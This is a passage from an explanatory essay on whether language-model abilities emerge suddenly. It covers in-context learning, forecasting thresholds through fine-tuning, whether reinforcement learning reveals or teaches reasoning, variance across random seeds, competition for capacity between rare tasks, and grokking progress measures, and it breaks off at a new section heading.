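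If that is right, small models may fail many unrelated tests for the same reason, which is that they learn too little from the examples. Each GPT-3 arithmetic prompt contained two worked examples, so the small models may have failed some problems because they didn't pick up the task. In that case, they would lack in-context learning, and their arithmetic ability might be present but hidden. On the digit grids, by contrast, the two complete rows are themselves the examples, so in-context learning is a large part of what the test measures.

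Lu and colleagues call the abilities "not truly emergent" because they result from this combination. But Wei and colleagues' definition does not depend on how an ability arises, so an ability built from in-context learning and memory can still meet it. The explanation also does not establish whether small models lack in-context learning or have a weak form of it.

Test scores can depend on this one skill even when two models are the same size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes an experiment in which Elhady and others continued training Llama 2 7B on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian text. One version was trained only on the new language, while the other's training text also included 20% English. The two ended with almost the same loss on the new language, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points.

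Elhady's group then gave both versions puzzles without natural language, such as picking the largest number in a list, where only the examples define the task. Within 2,000 training steps, the version trained without English had lost nearly all of its in-context learning, while the other had kept more than 94%. This loss came before the difference in test scores, which suggests that it was a cause of that difference. The timing doesn't prove it, because training without English also changed the network's parameters much more than training with English did.

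Berti and colleagues read the result as contradicting the link that Du and colleagues found between loss and ability. That reading seems too strong, since the link applies only to models trained on the same text. The result does show that a model can have a low loss on a language and still lack the skills that a test in that language requires.

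## Further training that may reveal an ability or teach it

Unlike asking in a simpler way, fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on examples of one task. If a small model guesses on an exam before fine-tuning and does well afterwards, the training may have revealed an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, did not settle which of these happens, but they found that the gain from fine-tuning can help forecast when larger models will beat chance without fine-tuning.

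### Forecasting a threshold from fine-tuned models

The study used the OpenLLaMA family of open models, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and four tests: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). With only a few worked examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter model stayed at or near the guessing level on all four tests throughout its pre-training, while the larger models rose above that level before their pre-training ended. The aim was to predict that rise from the smallest model alone.

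1. Take six to nine saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter model from different stages of pre-training.
2. Fine-tune each copy separately on all the training examples for a test and on random fractions of them, down to a sixteenth for MMLU and a 128th for CoLA. The smallest useful fractions often held a few hundred examples.
3. Fit a formula for how the threshold, the pre-training loss at which scores start to rise, moves with the number of examples.
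4. Extend the formula down to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which was between five and seven.

For a copy with pre-training loss L, fine-tuned on D examples, the fitted score is

$$A \max(E(D) - L,\ 0) + B$$

where B is the floor, A is the slope of the rise and E(D) is the threshold, given by

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

with constants k, α and C. More examples raise E(D), so weaker copies, which have a higher loss, can get past it. As an illustration, take k = 0.0005, α = 3 and C = 1.8. Fine-tuning on 14,000 examples then puts the threshold at a loss of 2.24, and fine-tuning on 1,000 puts it at 1.96. Setting D to 5 gives the forecast for a prompt with five worked examples, which is 1.80.

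| Test | Forecast threshold | Measured threshold | How far ahead a forecast still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 times the computation |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |

For the last column, Snell and colleagues dropped the most advanced copies one at a time and repeated the forecast. They counted a forecast as successful if it missed by no more than 0.1. That is fairly generous, because 0.1 is also the difference in loss between Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 13 and 34 billion parameters. The GSM8K figure does not reflect one failed forecast that used more advanced copies than the successful one. The method also needs plenty of data. The researchers drew each fraction of the training examples twice, and on CommonsenseQA the error was 1.56 using only one set of draws and 0.035 using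 only the other.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they could not check, for a hard programming test called APPS. The LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each solved 0.04% of the problems, and the model with 70 billion solved 0.16%. After fine-tuning these models, they predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They treat all three models' scores as no better than guessing. But the same models score reasonably well on easier programming tests, so their few successes on APPS probably reflect a weak ability.

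### What the fine-tuning supplied

On MMLU, there is fairly good evidence that fine-tuning reveals an ability rather than teaching it. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on the usual test questions and scored them on a separate set. With about 250 training questions per subject, the models could have learned few of the facts they needed for the new questions. But they could have learned to connect an answer with its letter, which small models often cannot do.

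The researchers also tried prefix tuning, which trains a short run of artificial tokens in front of the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It hardly moved the threshold, although it improved models already past it. Changing the parameters did move the threshold, even when the researchers restricted the change to rank 1. A rank-1 change to a 3,000 by 3,000 table of parameters has only about 6,000 adjustable numbers instead of nine million. This suggests that the training slightly adjusted existing abilities, though such a small change could also add a new procedure.

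Teaching is more plausible on GSM8K, because the training examples included worked solutions. Some of the gain may not come from revealing or teaching the ability at all. Even before the threshold, fine-tuned models scored slightly above the old floor, which Snell and colleagues attribute mostly to habits such as giving common answers. Always giving the most common answer in GSM8K's training set scores 2.6%.

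### Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code

Fine-tuning on worked solutions shows the model what to write. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers use this method widely for mathematics and code, and researchers disagree about whether it teaches anything new.

A common algorithm called GRPO has the model answer each question several times. Answer i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and its weight in training is

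$$\frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If one of the eight answers is right, it gets a weight of about 2.6 and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from them because they all score the same. When a model answers a question correctly only once in 1,000 tries, 99.2% of groups contain no right answer. The training can therefore also miss a weak ability, and it works mostly on questions the model can already answer now and then.

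Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training using pass@k, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k tries. They tested mathematics on six benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME, using Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They also tested programming and questions about diagrams, starting from models that already had some further training.

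The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a science and mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 tries.

An example shows how curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each question in one try, and training raises this to 90% on half of the questions and lowers it to zero on the rest. The score for one try rises from 2% to 45%. With 100 tries, the base model solves 87% of the questions and the trained model solves 50%. The curves cross at about 34 tries.

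Yue and colleagues also ran the training themselves on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH set. The table gives the model's scores on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on the 500 competition problems in MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 try | Omni-MATH, 256 tries | MATH500, 1 try | MATH500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
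| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The scores for one try rose steeply, but the scores for 256 tries hardly rose, and they fell on Omni-MATH. This fits the view that training mostly makes answers the model could already produce more frequent. But these data don't support the claim that base models consistently overtake trained ones. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and in their main comparison, the models trained with each of them scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500 at 256 tries.

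An average could hide newly solved problems if the trained model also failed on others that the base model had solved, so the researchers also listed the problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one range of problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

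Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, gave a different result. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions written by its much larger R1, and the distilled model scored higher than its base model at every k tested. So the pass@k comparison can show when training has widened the range of problems a model can solve.

Yue and colleagues also offer evidence from perplexity, which measures how improbable the tokens of a text are, on average, under a given model. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers were about as probable under the base model as the base model's own more typical answers. But an average can hide a decisive step. If a 1,000-token answer contains one token that the base model would choose once in a million times, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. The comparison shows that the trained model writes much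 as the base model does, but it gives little evidence about whether the base model would have found the key idea.

### Lucky answers in a thousand tries

Large values of k are hard to interpret in mathematics, because faulty reasoning can end in the right number. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picks one at random passes a question within 1,024 tries with probability

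$$1 - 0.999^{1024} \approx 0.64$$

That comes to about 19 of 30 questions, the same number the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 tries for their AIME curves, so if their list of solved problems comes from the same samples, many of those problems could have been solved by luck.

A model whose answers vary more is also more likely to get one right by luck over many attempts. A model that gives the same wrong number 1,024 times has in effect made only one guess. Reinforcement learning usually makes answers less varied, so lucky guesses could lift the base model's curve above the trained model's even if the two were equally able. Yue and colleagues partly tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model still solved fewer problems at large k.

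If the chance of a lucky hit is known, a researcher can correct for it. Let s be the chance of a real solution and g the chance that any other attempt hits the right number. The observed success probability is then p = s + (1 − s)g, so

$$s = \frac{p - g}{1 - g}$$

The correction is unreliable when successes are few. With g = 0.001, guessing produces three or more correct answers in 1,024 attempts on 8% of questions. On a 30-question test, a researcher would have to require at least six correct answers per question to keep the chance of crediting even one question solved by luck below 5%. A real model's g is also unknown, because its wrong answers are not spread evenly from 0 to 999.

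Yue and colleagues used a rougher method. They had the base model answer the AIME questions many times without writing any reasoning, then removed the questions it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time. The curves for the remaining 18 of the 30 questions looked much the same as before. The filter is stricter than necessary, because it would also remove questions that the model had a weak but real ability to answer directly.

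They then read the reasoning behind correct answers to questions that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of tries. On the filtered AIME set, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six such questions, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model had one for four of six. On GSM8K, the base model had one for 24 of 25 questions and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the diagram questions, both models had sound solutions for seven of eight.

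Checking solutions by hand is also difficult. Yue and colleagues print two AIME solutions by the base model as examples of correct reasoning. One problem asks how many of 900 residents own all four listed items, and the model reaches the correct answer, 73, from a correct formula. But it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when the model subtracts one from the other. Whether this counts as a real solution depends on whether the test is meant to measure the method or the whole calculation.

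The programming results are better evidence because a random program has almost no chance of passing a full set of checks. The curves crossed there too, so lucky guessing cannot fully explain it.

### Problems the base model never solved

The base model could solve most of the problems in these comparisons within a few hundred tries, which leaves little room to see a new ability. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for problems without that drawback. They cite ProRL, a 2025 study in which Mingjie Liu and others found that longer reinforcement learning helped on letter puzzles that the base model did badly on. But ProRL used a broad mixture of training problems, which makes it hard to tell where the gain came from.

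Sun and colleagues built a benchmark called DELTA, part of which comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols. The model must write a program that accepts some tapes and rejects others, for example accepting only those that contain green, green, red, blue, blue. The programming language is new, so it cannot have appeared in the model's pre-training data.

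The base model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, solved none of 100 such puzzles in 128 tries each. Training that rewarded only complete solutions failed, as expected from GRPO's formula. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of test tapes a program handled correctly. Performance improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, fewer than 1% of programs passed for about another 450 steps, and then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

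The base model may have had a very weak ability despite scoring zero before training. Its 12,800 failures rule out an average success probability above about 0.02% on those puzzles, but a model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries would still have a 28% chance of failing all of them. The training was also extensive. The 450 steps alone, at 768 programs each, took about 346,000 attempts.

Another of Sun's experiments is stronger evidence of teaching. Instead of giving partial credit, the researchers first trained the model on simple puzzles and then on one of two intermediate kinds. One required matching patterns of colours, and the other required reading the colours as binary digits and comparing the result with a number. The two were about equally hard and used the same programming language, but only the pattern puzzles prepared the model to master the original task. Familiarity with the language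 was therefore not enough, and the model needed practice in something closer to that task. Partial credit also failed on a harder kind of puzzle, where the model never got above zero.

### Old skills in new combinations

A new ability may also be a combination of old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model a set of string functions, each of which turns one string of characters into another. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks that required applying one function to the result of another. The model learned to handle pairs of functions it had not practised and longer chains. The skill also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations.

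Neither reinforcement learning on the single functions alone nor next-token training on the same combined tasks produced this skill. In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that the sceptical reading of pass@k holds only where the base model already does well.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found similar gains in Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had seen in training and expressions of unfamiliar shapes, though they still struggled with some lopsided expressions.

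The results are less encouraging when training covers only the separate skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems, reinforcement learning improved performance on greatest common divisors and on polynomial roots but not on problems that combined the two. Sun and colleagues had more success with programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on separate features such as gravity and moving walls, their model passed 60 to 70% of several combined tests, up from near zero. They suggest that pieces of code are easier to join than steps of a mathematical argument. The model still scored near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding a starting position from which the motion repeats exactly.

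Work from 2026 has not ended the disagreement. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which strategies a 1.5-billion-parameter model had seen before reinforcement learning. The problems used arithmetic modulo 11 with scrambled symbols. In some, the model had to find the result of a series of steps. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting value. A model could work forwards from the start or backwards from the result.

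Models that had seen a single strategy improved only on the problems that suited it. A model that had seen both strategies but chose between them at random went from about 80% on short problems to at least 95% on longer ones of both kinds. Most of that gain came from learning when to use each strategy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategy appear, but their training penalized moving far from the starting model, which would have made a new strategy harder to find.

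*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* takes a middle position, that reinforcement learning can extract separate skills from longer worked solutions and recombine them for new problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) adds that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practice on the separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. If a model has all the skills but has never combined them, whether training revealed or taught the combination is partly a choice of words. The evidence supports the claim that, before training, the model had the separate skills but could not reliably combine them.

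### Telling revealing from teaching

The less training it takes to bring out an ability, the stronger the case that the model already had it. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) uses a single problem, and any broad improvement from one problem would have to draw mainly on what the model already knew. A useful control is to reward answers regardless of whether they are right, because any resulting gain cannot have come from feedback about correct answers. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite work in which such rewards still amplified behaviour from pre-training.

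Gains on new material rule out memorised answers, but they do not by themselves show that training revealed an ability. The training may have taught it, just as lessons can teach a child to add numbers that never came up in class. The test is more informative if the training leaves out the ability being tested. For MMLU, a researcher could train a small model to match letters with the names of colours and then test it on law. If its law score rose, the model must already have had the knowledge of law, because the training contained none.

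Giving a weaker model the same training as a stronger one helps show how much the result depends on the starting point. *Composition-RL* (2026) compared reinforcement learning on ordinary problems with reinforcement learning on pairs of linked problems, then tested the models on chains of three. After training on ordinary problems, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 40% and a 14-billion-parameter model 70%. After training on linked pairs, they averaged 69% and 80%. The gap shrank from 30 points to 11, so training could remove much of the smaller model's earlier deficit. But both models may already have had the necessary component skills. A better control would be a model that almost certainly lacks them, such as a very early copy from pre-training.

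Snell and colleagues have data of that kind. On MMLU, fine-tuning on all the examples raised later copies of a model above the floor but not the earliest ones, so the examples alone were not enough. On CoLA, the full training set raised every copy above the floor, even one that had seen only about 1% of its pre-training text. Between these extremes, a weaker copy needs more examples. With the illustrative constants used earlier, a copy with a loss of 1.96 needs about 1,000 examples to reach the threshold, and one with a loss of 2.24 needs about 14,000. The curve between them has no break that would separate revealing an ability from teaching it.

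## The same model size trained from many random seeds

A language model starts training from random weights and usually sees its training text in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so another seed produces a different network of the same size. Because training is expensive, researchers usually plot one run per size. If the small model on such a plot scores zero, readers cannot tell whether models of that size are unable to learn the task or whether this run happened not to learn it.

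Asking more questions or drawing more samples does not show what share of networks of that size would learn the task, because both measure only how often one network succeeds. A network with no working method for addition will probably still fail on its hundred-thousandth try, even if the next seed would have produced a network that adds almost perfectly.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured this share in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training small models from hundreds of seeds. They conclude that a jump in an individual model's score can be real even though the chance of learning the ability rises gradually with size.

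### Different curves from the same odds

Suppose 10% of runs learn a task at the smallest of three model sizes, 40% at the middle size and 80% at the largest. Successful runs score 50%, 70% and 90% at those sizes, and failed runs score zero. If many researchers each train one model per size, their curves of score against size will be quite different.

| Scores from smallest to largest | Share of researchers | Shape of the curve |
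|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 90 | 43% | Flat, then a jump at the largest size |
| 0, 70, 90 | 29% | A jump at the middle size |
| 0, 0, 0 | 11% | Flat throughout |
| 50, 70, 90 | 3% | A steady rise |
| Any other combination | 14% | A fall somewhere |

The most common conclusion would be that the ability emerges at the largest size, although a tenth of the smallest models have it. The averages over all the runs would be 5%, 28% and 72%, from the smallest size to the largest. A few extra seeds would not reliably correct the mistake. There is a 35% chance that ten runs at the smallest size would all fail, and a researcher would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success.

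Zhao and colleagues found real curves of both kinds on a counting task, where a model sees two numbers and has to write out every number from the first to the second. With the same data and training settings, seed 93 gave an abrupt curve and seed 205 a nearly straight one. They picked these two as the extremes among 250 seeds. (Using one seed number at every size does not link the runs, since networks of different sizes start from unrelated random weights.)

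### Sums longer than any in training

In their main experiment, they trained small networks from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, so a model could pass only if it had learned a procedure that works on numbers longer than those in its training. The models wrote each answer starting from the last digit, the order in which people carry, and position markers helped them match up the digits.

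In one series, the networks had six layers, each with 1 to 12 attention heads, which are units that collect information from earlier tokens. In the other, they had 1 to 12 layers with eight heads each. The researchers trained 200 seeds at each size and tested each model on 64,000 sums, enough to keep the standard error of a score below 0.2 percentage points. Large differences between seeds therefore come from the networks, not from noise in the test.

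At many sizes, the scores formed a low cluster and a high one. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from the low cluster to the high one. The share of runs that scored above 20%, which the researchers counted as successes, mostly rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. Some runs still failed at the largest sizes. All the models had trained until they stopped improving on the shorter sums, so the failed runs had some ability to add but lacked a procedure that extends to longer numbers.

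On the counting task, widening a four-layer network made successful runs (those scoring above 50%) first less common and then more common, so the average score followed a U shape. The successful runs kept improving as width increased. A larger model can therefore score worse than a smaller one because fewer runs succeed at its size, even though its successful runs are better.

### Clusters under a continuous score

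Exact match could have exaggerated the split between seeds. If three networks get each digit right with probabilities of 90%, 99% and 99.9%, and their errors are independent, they would score about 1.5%, 67% and 96% on 40-digit answers.

Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, averaged over the test sums. Averaging over all the tokens would have hidden the rare errors among the many correct digits. The worst-token loss has no cutoff, but the addition models still formed two clusters at the sizes where their accuracy had split. On the counting task, the failed runs were more spread out. The cutoff in exact match therefore does not explain the addition models' two clusters, contrary to what one would expect from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's account of jumps.

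The measure still does not show how much a failed run had learned. A network that predicts 39 digits well but is confidently wrong about one has a high worst-token loss, just like a network that gets every digit wrong.

A run can also fail because the network learned a different rule. In another experiment, small networks turned English statements into questions. The training questions all fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a wrong rule, which moves the first one. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule produces a question starting with "Does my unicorn", but the wrong rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The researchers trained networks from 80 seeds per setting. With a training mix that favoured the correct rule, three-layer networks scored around 70%, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%.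 The networks that scored 0% did not have a weak form of the ability, because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. They scored lower than the three-layer networks, which followed neither rule consistently.

### The smallest size at which any run succeeds

The counting task provides the clearest evidence that some models lack an ability altogether. One-layer networks counted almost perfectly on sequences of up to 30 numbers, the longest in training. On sequences of 60, every seed failed at every width tested. By the rule for zero successes, 250 failed seeds at a given width mean that the true success rate is at most about 1.2%. Adding layers helped, but adding heads did not.

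On addition, successful runs appeared abruptly once six-layer networks had two heads per layer, or once eight-head networks had three layers. Zhao and colleagues call this point the minimum capacity for the task. It lies below the size at which most runs succeed, so a researcher with one run per size would probably put the threshold too high. (The exact depth is uncertain. An appendix lists two-layer networks among those whose addition scores split most clearly, which doesn't fit a minimum of three layers.)

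Even hundreds of failed runs show only that this training procedure rarely or never produces a general method. A network of the same size with different weights might still be able to carry one out.

### Qwen models with part of the network reset

Hundreds of full pre-training runs of a large model would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated them with Qwen2.5 base models. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then trained the whole network further on mixes of news text and training questions for the MMLU exam. They report 80 resets for each mix.

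When exam questions made up 5% of the training data, most copies of the model with 0.5 billion parameters scored close to 0% on MMLU. With 10% exam questions, the copies formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other at 25% (the guessing level) or higher. With more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around the guessing level or higher.

The loss on the exam answers also formed clusters at 10%. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the nearest one with a single peak, gave p < 0.001. The copies' training loss had one smooth peak, so random variation in training did not split every measure into clusters.

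But the exam clusters are weak evidence of what the copies know. A copy that scores far below the guessing level is usually failing to answer with a valid letter, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the low cluster to this failure. Those copies may still know some law or history that the test doesn't detect, while copies at 25% may have learned only to answer with a letter. The experiment also kept most of the network's original weights, so it measures how reliably a damaged model recovers an exam skill. A new model may acquire that skill more or less reliably.

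The comparison between sizes is uneven too. When exam questions made up 10% of the training mix, every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored at or above the guessing level. But these copies went through the training data five times, while the smaller model's went through it twice. An appendix also lists only 20 resets per mix for the larger model, compared with 80 for the smaller one.

### Seeds in full pre-training

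Full pre-training seems to depend less on the random seed, at least in average scores. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained nine new seeds of the Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, giving ten per size with the originals. Benchmark accuracy was generally consistent between seeds. The only two outliers were 410-million-parameter runs whose training loss spiked. On the hardest tests, such as ARC-Challenge, models of every size performed at chance.

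However, models with similar average scores can answer individual questions differently. On the two exams that van der Wal and colleagues show in most detail, agreement between models trained from different seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper difference in the same family of models. The researchers showed each model a string followed by all but the last token of the same string, and checked whether the model's most probable next token completed the copy. Some seeds at the smaller sizes never learned to do this, while all ten seeds succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. When a model learned the task, its probability for the correct token rose abruptly as it acquired the attention patterns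 needed for copying.

That result comes from a single prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several strings on the 410-million-parameter models, they kept only the seeds that could copy every string, and their table lists seven seeds. Testing with one prompt had therefore made the ability look more reliable than it was.

Some larger models also vary more than the Pythia averages suggest. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Substantial differences remained when the data order was the same and only the starting weights changed.

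Differences between random seeds do not seem to explain why MMLU scores stay flat. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. After 210 billion tokens, the models averaged 25.9% in the letter format, little better than guessing, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between seeds. In the cloze format, which leaves out the letters, they averaged 37.5%, and scores varied even less between seeds. All ten therefore seem to have had some ability that the letter format hid, and none had learned to use the letters early by luck.

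Madaan and colleagues also trained one 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and its letter-format score jumped at about 800 billion tokens. This is consistent with Du and colleagues' finding of a threshold that depends on the amount of training. However, if only a few per cent of seeds succeed, a sample of ten could easily include no successes.

### Why small models lose rare tasks

Zhao and colleagues suggest that abilities compete for a small model's limited capacity, with chance influencing which ones it learns. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this competition and found that rare tasks tend to lose it. They start from a common formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

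$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are positive constants. More data shrinks the last term towards zero but leaves the middle one unchanged. Huang and colleagues set α to 0.46, so making the model ten times larger divides the middle term by 2.9. A large model with enough data can therefore reach a lower loss than the small one could reach even with unlimited data. This assumes that the formula still holds for unlimited data, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not. The argument also does not show what the small model fails to learn.

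To find out, they trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 tasks that involved predicting numbers. Each task depends on its own features of the input, and a network of width N has room for N features. Huang and colleagues prove that the best network keeps the features with the highest utility,

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

where πₖ is how often task k appears and λₖ,ⱼ is how much feature j contributes to it.

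Suppose one task makes up 92% of the data and another makes up 8%, and each task's features contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.92, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.06, while the rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.08. A network with room for three features uses all of them for the common task. One with room for four also learns the rare task's first feature. The smaller network had enough room to represent that feature, and would have learned it if the rare task had been more common.

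Small networks also forget rare tasks between encounters. Huang and colleagues withheld one task for stretches of training, some lasting at least 1,280 steps, then presented it in a concentrated batch that kept its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch, but updates for common tasks erased that learning before the next batch. Wide networks kept some of what they had learned and added to it each time.

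The researchers then tested the idea in OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They assigned secret values from 0 to 99 to 100 random tokens and inserted short sequences about them into ordinary training text. In one task, the model had to indicate whether the first token's value was smaller than the second's. In the other, it had to add the two values and drop any hundreds. The models could learn these values only from the inserted sequences, and the test used pairs left out of training.

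Larger models learned the tasks from less frequent examples than smaller models needed. The loss was higher when examples of the comparison task came in batches far apart than when the same number came at short intervals. Updates from ordinary text often interfered with the neurons that the comparison task relied on in the 20-million-parameter model, but hardly did so in the 1-billion-parameter model.

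*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about text that is dense in facts. In its theory, a model uses its limited capacity wherever that reduces the loss most. It learns the facts only if it is large enough or they make up enough of the training data, so knowledge can appear suddenly when either the model's size or the share of facts in the data increases.

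On this account, a small model can really lack an ability that a model of its size could learn from different data. Huang and colleagues suggest that showing a model more examples of a task may be more efficient than making the model larger. They don't claim that competition explains every advantage of size, since a network may also be unable to represent a solution or may need more data to find one. Their frequency comparisons at each OLMo size don't test the effect of the seed, so a small model that failed to learn a rare task might have learned it from another seed.

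## Changes inside the network before the score moves

A small network that never learned a rare task may still have learned part of what the task requires. That part may not affect the network's answers until it has learned the rest, so researchers look for it in the network's weights and internal states, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and answering.

Most of this evidence comes from tracking one model through training, not from comparing models of different sizes. It may not fully apply to small models, because an early copy of a network has more training ahead of it, while a small model with a flat score may have finished. However, Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes scored about the same once they had the same pre-training loss, so an early copy of a large model may resemble a finished small one. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also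 reports that skills appear in a largely consistent order in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Neither result shows that an early large model and a finished small one are alike internally. But if one network can build part of a mechanism while its score stays flat, a small model's flat score doesn't rule out a partly built mechanism.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer networks to add modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The researchers trained the networks on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers and tested them on the rest. The networks soon got every training sum right by memorising the answers, but their accuracy on the test sums stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, test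 accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues first worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and it does this for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Adding numbers then becomes adding angles, which the network does with identities such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

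For every possible answer c, the network computes cos(w(a + b − c)) at each of the five frequencies and adds up the results. All five cosines equal 1 at the right answer. One frequency alone would hardly be enough, because with k = 14 an answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998. But with k = 35 the same wrong answer gets −0.99, so the sum favours the right one. When the researchers removed the five frequencies from the network's output, performance fell to chance, whereas removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

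They then applied two measures to earlier copies of the network. The restricted loss measures the network's error when only the five frequencies are kept in its output, and it falls as the circuit for adding angles starts to work. The excluded loss measures the error on the training sums with those frequencies removed. It rises when the network comes to rely on the circuit even for sums it had memorised.

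| Passes through the training data | Loss on test sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 (memorising) | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 (circuit forms) | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 (memorised answers fade) | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The test loss is a continuous metric, but it stayed flat for 8,000 passes while the circuit formed. Replacing exact match with a finer score would not have revealed this progress.

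Late in that stretch, leftovers of the memorised solution masked the ability. On a given test sum, for example, the circuit might add 5 points to the right answer's score while the leftovers add 9 to a wrong one. The restricted loss removes the leftovers, so the right answer wins. Training removed them because it included weight decay, a steady pressure towards smaller weights, and the circuit needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, these networks never grokked. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), explaining grokking as this kind of competition passed a real test by correctly predicting that a network could also "ungrok", or lose its general solution after further training on too few examples.

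Researchers need a finished network to define the two measures, since nobody would have known beforehand to look for those five frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this requirement as typical of progress measures. A small model that never succeeds has no finished mechanism to analyze, and a larger model may solve the task differently. Nanda and colleagues also could not use their measures to predict when the jump would come.

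### Finding three bits out of fifty

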